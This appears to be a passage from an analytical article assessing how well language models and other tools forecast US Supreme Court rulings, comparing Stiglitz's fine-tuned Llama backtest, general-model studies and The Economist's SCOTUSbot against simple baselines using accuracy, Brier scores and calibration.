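Stiglitz fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on the justices' votes from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The dataset, including the 2024–25 test term, has about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes. Other language models first converted the lower court's decision, the briefs and the argument transcript into a structured file. The file described the legal stakes, how often each justice questioned each side, how friendly the questions were and the order of interruptions. The fine-tuned model then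 estimated the probability that each justice would vote to reverse in each case.

Stiglitz tested the model on the whole 2024–25 term, which it had never trained on. If Stiglitz had split all the cases at random, the model would have trained on some of that term's rulings while forecasting others. It could then have learned that year's alliances among the justices, which no forecaster knew when the term began. The model in an earlier study by Kaufman and colleagues forecast 74% of cases correctly with a random split, and this advantage may explain some of its accuracy.

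Stiglitz also trained a version without the oral argument data. The case counts below are calculated from the accuracy he reports for each version.

| 2024–25 term | Full model | Without oral argument | Always "reverse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes right | 74% | 70% | 65% |
| Cases right | 46 of 56 | 40 of 56 | 41 of 56 |
| Reversals identified | 39 of 41 | 37 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Affirmances identified | 7 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

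The full model predicted an affirmance in only nine cases and was right in seven of them, which put it five cases ahead of the rule. Coin flips would get at least seven of nine right about 9% of the time, so the lead is promising but could be luck.

The model's Brier score on cases was 0.16. Always forecasting a 65% chance of reversal, the older rate that a forecaster could have known beforehand, would have scored 0.20, so the model's skill is about 0.2. The lead of 0.04 is uncertain too. If the differences between the two forecasts varied from case to case as much as they did for the invented model in the scoring section, the 95% margin would be about plus or minus 0.06.

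On individual votes, the expected calibration error was 0.058 with ten bins. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average an error of roughly 0.04 on 500 independent votes, and votes in the same case are not independent. The result is therefore consistent with good calibration, but one term of data is too little to rule out moderate calibration errors.

In most of its mistakes, the model predicted a reversal and the court affirmed. Stiglitz lists five unanimous affirmances that the model got wrong, including the decision on the law that threatened to ban TikTok, but his breakdown by vote count allows for only three mistakes in unanimous cases. He attributes the mistakes to the model predicting the usual result, reversal, when a technical case gives it little information. That is a sensible way to maximize accuracy, but it makes the model least useful to a party defending a win from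 the lower court.

The FantasySCOTUS crowd had trouble with the same kinds of cases as the model. It got 87% of the unanimous cases right, the same as the model, and half of the 7–2 cases, compared with the model's 60%. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the cases themselves. FantasySCOTUS's founder wrote in an April 2026 post on The Volokh Conspiracy that interest in the contest had faded, partly because the Court had become more predictable. But the Court hasn't become easier to predict with crude models. The six-fact model from 2002 did slightly worse on cases when Stiglitz retrained it for 2024–25.

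### What oral argument and the month of decision reveal

Without the oral argument transcripts, the model predicted one fewer case correctly than the rule that always predicts reversal, so its entire advantage over that rule on cases depended on the transcripts. The briefs and the lower court's opinion helped it predict votes, but the better vote predictions corrected too few case predictions for it to beat the rule.

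Giving the model the transcripts helped much more for some justices than for others. Accuracy rose by at least ten percentage points for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but hardly changed or fell slightly for Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Gorsuch was the hardest to predict from the written material, with accuracy of about 55%. Some justices may reveal more through their questions, or the written record may be a poorer guide to how they think. One term of data isn't enough to separate these explanations, and with about 56 votes per justice, some of the variation is chance.

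This is a strong reason for a live test to collect one forecast before argument and another after it. A lawyer deciding whether to settle before argument would have only the earlier, weaker forecast, and the 82% figure doesn't apply to that one.

The model's accuracy also rose from about two-thirds for cases decided from March to May to 90% for those decided in June. Stiglitz's explanation is that the last cases of a term are controversial but legally familiar, so the justices divide along well-established lines. Many of the spring cases raise narrower questions and produce unusual coalitions. Users can't rely on this pattern to decide which forecasts to trust, because nobody knows on the day of the argument when the ruling will come.

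Criminal procedure looked like the hardest area. The model got six of ten cases right there, compared with all eight on civil rights and 11 of 12 on judicial power. But a model with an 82% chance of getting each case right would get six or fewer of ten right about 9% of the time, so one score that low is unsurprising when several areas are compared.

The Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’* reports Sotomayor's worry that successful AI forecasts mean the Court isn't open enough to new ideas. In Stiglitz's test, her votes and Jackson's were the easiest to forecast, at 86% accuracy, and Alito's were the hardest, at 67%.

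### Whether the rulings could have reached Stiglitz's model

Stiglitz ran this test after the rulings, so it is a backtest. The base model probably had not seen those rulings, because Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models dates from July 2024 and the test term opened that October. Llama may well have already learned many of the earlier rulings that Stiglitz used to train it further. That training could have taught the model to rely on recall, which would have lowered its score because recall would not have helped with the new cases.

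The models that prepared the case files are a bigger concern. Stiglitz calls them only "frontier LLMs," and the training data of a model released in late 2025 could have included the outcomes of the 2024–25 cases. If it did, the model's description of the legal stakes might have favored the winning side.

The version without oral argument provides a partial check for leaks. It used the same descriptions of the stakes, so a large leak in them should have raised its score well above that of always predicting reversal. It beat that rule by only five points on votes and didn't beat it on cases, so a large leak in the descriptions seems unlikely. The oral argument data could still contain leaks, particularly where a model had to judge whether a question was friendly. Leaks are much less likely to have affected the counts of questions.

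Stiglitz says that fixing some malformed training data raised accuracy by two to four points, about as much as including oral argument improved predictions of votes.

Stiglitz's live forecasts for the 2025–26 term avoid these problems as long as their dates are accurate. His article appeared in April 2026, before most of that term's major rulings, and gives no results for them.

### General-purpose models and the 6–3 habit

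Fine-tuning may not be necessary. Stiglitz cites *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (2026), by Amit Haim and colleagues, which prompted several general models to predict the 2023–24 term without fine-tuning them. The models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, which Stiglitz describes as slightly worse than the human crowds did that term. The best model was as accurate as Stiglitz's, though on a different set of cases.

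This result is hard to interpret because the Court had finished the 2023–24 term by early July 2024, so the training data of any model trained on later text could include coverage of the rulings. The models' scores also ranged only from 76% to 82%, a difference of three or four cases in a term of this size, which is too few to rank them.

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) evaluated GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the Supreme Court's 2025–26 term, 59 in all according to *The Supreme Court in Review* (Bomboy, 2026). This later term provides a cleaner test because all four models came out before arguments began in October 2025. Unless their developers changed them later, the models can't have learned the rulings in training, so contamination would come mainly from web searches made after a decision.

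Some of the predictions were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on votes came from the justices' usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the particular case. The models also predicted too many ideologically divided rulings, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court then resolved on narrow, often technical grounds.

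A model can do well on votes this way. Suppose the Court decides ten cases, all in favor of the side that the conservative justices prefer, with three decided 6–3 along ideological lines and seven unanimously. A model that predicts the same 6–3 split every time gets all ten winners and 69 of the 90 votes (77%) right, even though it never predicts a unanimous ruling. If three of the unanimous rulings went the other way, it would still get two-thirds of the votes right.

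Sarah Isgur, the editor of SCOTUSblog, found the same tendency in an informal test. She writes in *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* that she gave a popular AI model the briefs from each case in the 2024–25 term.

| Vote | Share the model predicted | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 21% | 42% |
| 6–3 | 42% | 15% |

She takes this as evidence that language models are bad at predicting outcomes, but vote counts don't show how often the model picked the winner. She also doesn't name the model or say when she ran it.

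The gap in vote counts could appear even if a model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model gives every case a 40% chance of a 6–3 ruling and a 35% chance of a unanimous one. If asked for a single vote count, it will predict 6–3 every time, although its own probabilities imply that about a third of the rulings will be unanimous. Asking for the probability of each vote count would show whether the model misjudges the Court or is only naming the most likely result.

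Isgur attributes the habit to the media coverage that models learn from, which increasingly describes the Court in partisan terms. This is plausible, and Stiglitz's fine-tuned model made a related mistake in *Thompson v. United States*, a case about a conviction for false statements to a federal banking agency. It predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would side with the prosecution, but they voted for the defendant. Stiglitz suggests that the model gave too much weight to their usual skepticism toward criminal defendants and too little to their commitment to the wording of statutes. The statute in this case covered only "false" statements, not misleading ones.

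Predicting too many ideological splits hurts a model's accuracy more in some terms than in others. *How did Trump do in the most recent U.S. Supreme Court term?* (Schramm, 2026) reports, citing SCOTUSblog's statistics, that ideological 6–3 splits rose from 9% of cases in 2024–25 to 22.7% in 2025–26. A model that predicted too many splits would have looked better in the second term without having improved. Stillwell and Harrington still found too many predicted splits in 2025–26.

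### SCOTUSbot on three Trump cases

*The Economist* has used SCOTUSbot since summer 2025. The first version used material including legal briefs and oral arguments, according to Village Magazine. The 2026 version builds a "digital twin" of each justice from their votes, speeches and writings, and uses the nine twins to predict a ruling.

The Economist published predictions on three major cases before the Supreme Court decided them. *Trump v. Barbara* concerned the president's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. *Trump v. Cook* concerned his attempt to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, and *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned his dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The April forecast appeared in *Our prediction for how SCOTUS will rule on birthright citizenship* (2026), and the May forecasts appeared in *How the Supreme Court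 both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026).

| Case | Published forecast | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Barbara* | 2 April: Trump loses 5–4 or 6–3 | Trump lost, 5–4 on the Constitution |
| *Barbara* | 28 May: Trump loses 8–1 | Same ruling |
| *Cook* | 28 May: Trump loses 7–2 or 6–3 | Trump lost 5–4 |
| *Slaughter* | 28 May: Trump wins | Trump won 6–3 |

SCOTUSbot got all three winners right. Its May vote counts for *Barbara* and *Cook* were wrong, and both showed a more united Court than the one that ruled. Errors in the other tests tended to run the other way, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern. The actual vote in *Cook* is inferred from Wake Up To Politics' *Trump's Three Biggest Miscalculations*, which lists Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh as joining the three liberal justices.

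In *Barbara*, the earlier forecast was better. The bot made it from the briefs, and the magazine published it the day after argument. By late May the prediction had changed to 8–1, which put at least two justices on the wrong side. Later information may have made this forecast worse, though oral argument helped on average in Stiglitz's test.

The exact vote in *Barbara* also depends on the question asked. Kavanaugh agreed that the order was unlawful, but he relied on a federal statute. Schramm notes that counting him makes the vote 6–3. The April range covers the vote with or without him, so a grader would mark it correct either way, but a forecast that allows two outcomes is easier to get right than a forecast of one.

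None of the three winners was hard to predict, and a careful newspaper reader could have matched the bot on all three. Schramm describes Trump's major defeats that term as largely expected, and *The Economist* itself wrote in May that the justices had seemed skeptical at argument in both *Cook* and *Barbara*. In *Slaughter*, the Court had already let the dismissal stand while the case continued, an emergency order that Harvard Law School's *Evaluating Supreme Court’s 2025-26 term* describes as an early sign of the result.

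Like the *Chatrie* predictions, the published forecasts are vote counts without probabilities, so they have no Brier score. *The Economist* wrote that two earlier versions were "reasonably accurate" on important rulings, but gave no figures. Its May article also includes several of the magazine's own predictions, such as looser limits on campaign finance, which shouldn't count toward the bot's record.

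### How readable the 2025–26 arguments were

If general models mostly predict ideology, the natural baseline for them is a forecast based on ideology alone. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, examines that kind of baseline on 56 signed decisions with 495 individual votes. The baseline uses Martin–Quinn scores, which place each justice on a liberal-to-conservative scale according to past votes. Feldman compares it with simple measures of oral argument, such as how many words and speaking turns the justices directed at each side, and with models that combine ideology and argument. He also includes the rule of always picking the petitioner, who historically wins at least 66% of the time.

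These measures need no language model, so comparing a model's forecasts with them could show what the model adds beyond a word count and a list of the justices' leanings. But Feldman applied them after the term had ended, and with several measures and only 56 decisions, the best measure's fit will be partly due to chance.

Feldman also describes three oral arguments that varied in how well they indicated the ruling. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting rights case, the justices' questions pointed clearly toward the eventual ruling. In *Barbara*, they indicated who would win but not which justices would join the majority. After the argument in *Chatrie*, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow geofence warrants, but the Court ruled for Chatrie. National Law Review tested three legal AI products after the argument in that case, and all three correctly predicted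 a reversal.

### Old models and missing probabilities

The published accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do with a court case, because language models have improved quickly since these tests. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the four models that Stillwell and Harrington tested date from 2025. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026 specialized AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models were only about six months behind them.

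Better general forecasting may not correct the models' tendency to predict 6–3 rulings. If the tendency comes from the way people write about the Court, newer models could share it, because they have been trained on even more of that writing. They may correct for it by reasoning about base rates, but this would have to be tested. Repeating Stillwell and Harrington's test with a model released in autumn 2026 wouldn't be enough, because that model may have learned the 2025–26 rulings in training.

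Only Stiglitz reports both a Brier score and a calibration error. He writes that he knows of no earlier attempt to predict Supreme Court votes that reported calibration. Stillwell and Harrington's main findings are about accuracy and divided votes. Isgur's test, SCOTUSbot's published forecasts and the *Chatrie* predictions contain no probabilities to score. Stiglitz could compare only accuracy for Haim and colleagues.

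The evidence on calibration therefore comes from one fine-tuned model tested on one term. It can't be applied to a chatbot that a lawyer might ask about a case, because fine-tuning on a thousand rulings teaches a model how often the justices reverse, and a chatbot's estimate of that rate may be very different.

### The term now under way and other courts

The Court began hearing the 2026–27 cases on 5 October 2026. A tester can still seal forecasts for most of that term's cases, and the Court should finish issuing its rulings by about the start of July 2027.

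Supreme Court Report, a site that follows the Court's docket, estimates the chance that the justices will grant each pending petition on the paid docket, which excludes petitions from people who can't afford the filing fee. It updates these odds three times a day. The base rate is 4.1%, and forecasting that for every petition would produce a Brier score of about 0.04. A language model would have to beat both that score and the site's odds to show any skill at this task.

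The highest odds are the most informative part of the list. In September 2026, the top ten petitions had chances between 56% and 75%, which add up to 6.4 expected grants. If the odds were right and the decisions independent, the Court would take three or fewer of the ten only about 3% of the time, so even this small group could reveal serious overconfidence. The tester has to save the odds before the Court acts and note which list they came from, because the same petition can have different odds on different lists. The site gave *United States v. Jackson* a 72% chance on its list of recent filings and 75% on its list of all pending petitions.

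There is much less evidence on language model forecasts outside the Supreme Court. The backtest by Lera and colleagues covers far more cases than all the Supreme Court tests combined, but it made its forecasts with decision trees. The work on pending applications to the European Court of Human Rights used text classifiers that are several generations old. Nobody seems to have published a scored test of a current general-purpose model on pending appeals in the lower courts or on agency decisions.

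Stiglitz names the federal appeals courts as the next step, because they decide many more cases and have less freedom to depart from precedent. Accuracy would be a nearly useless measure there, because always predicting "affirmed" would be right in about 92% of appeals decided on the merits.
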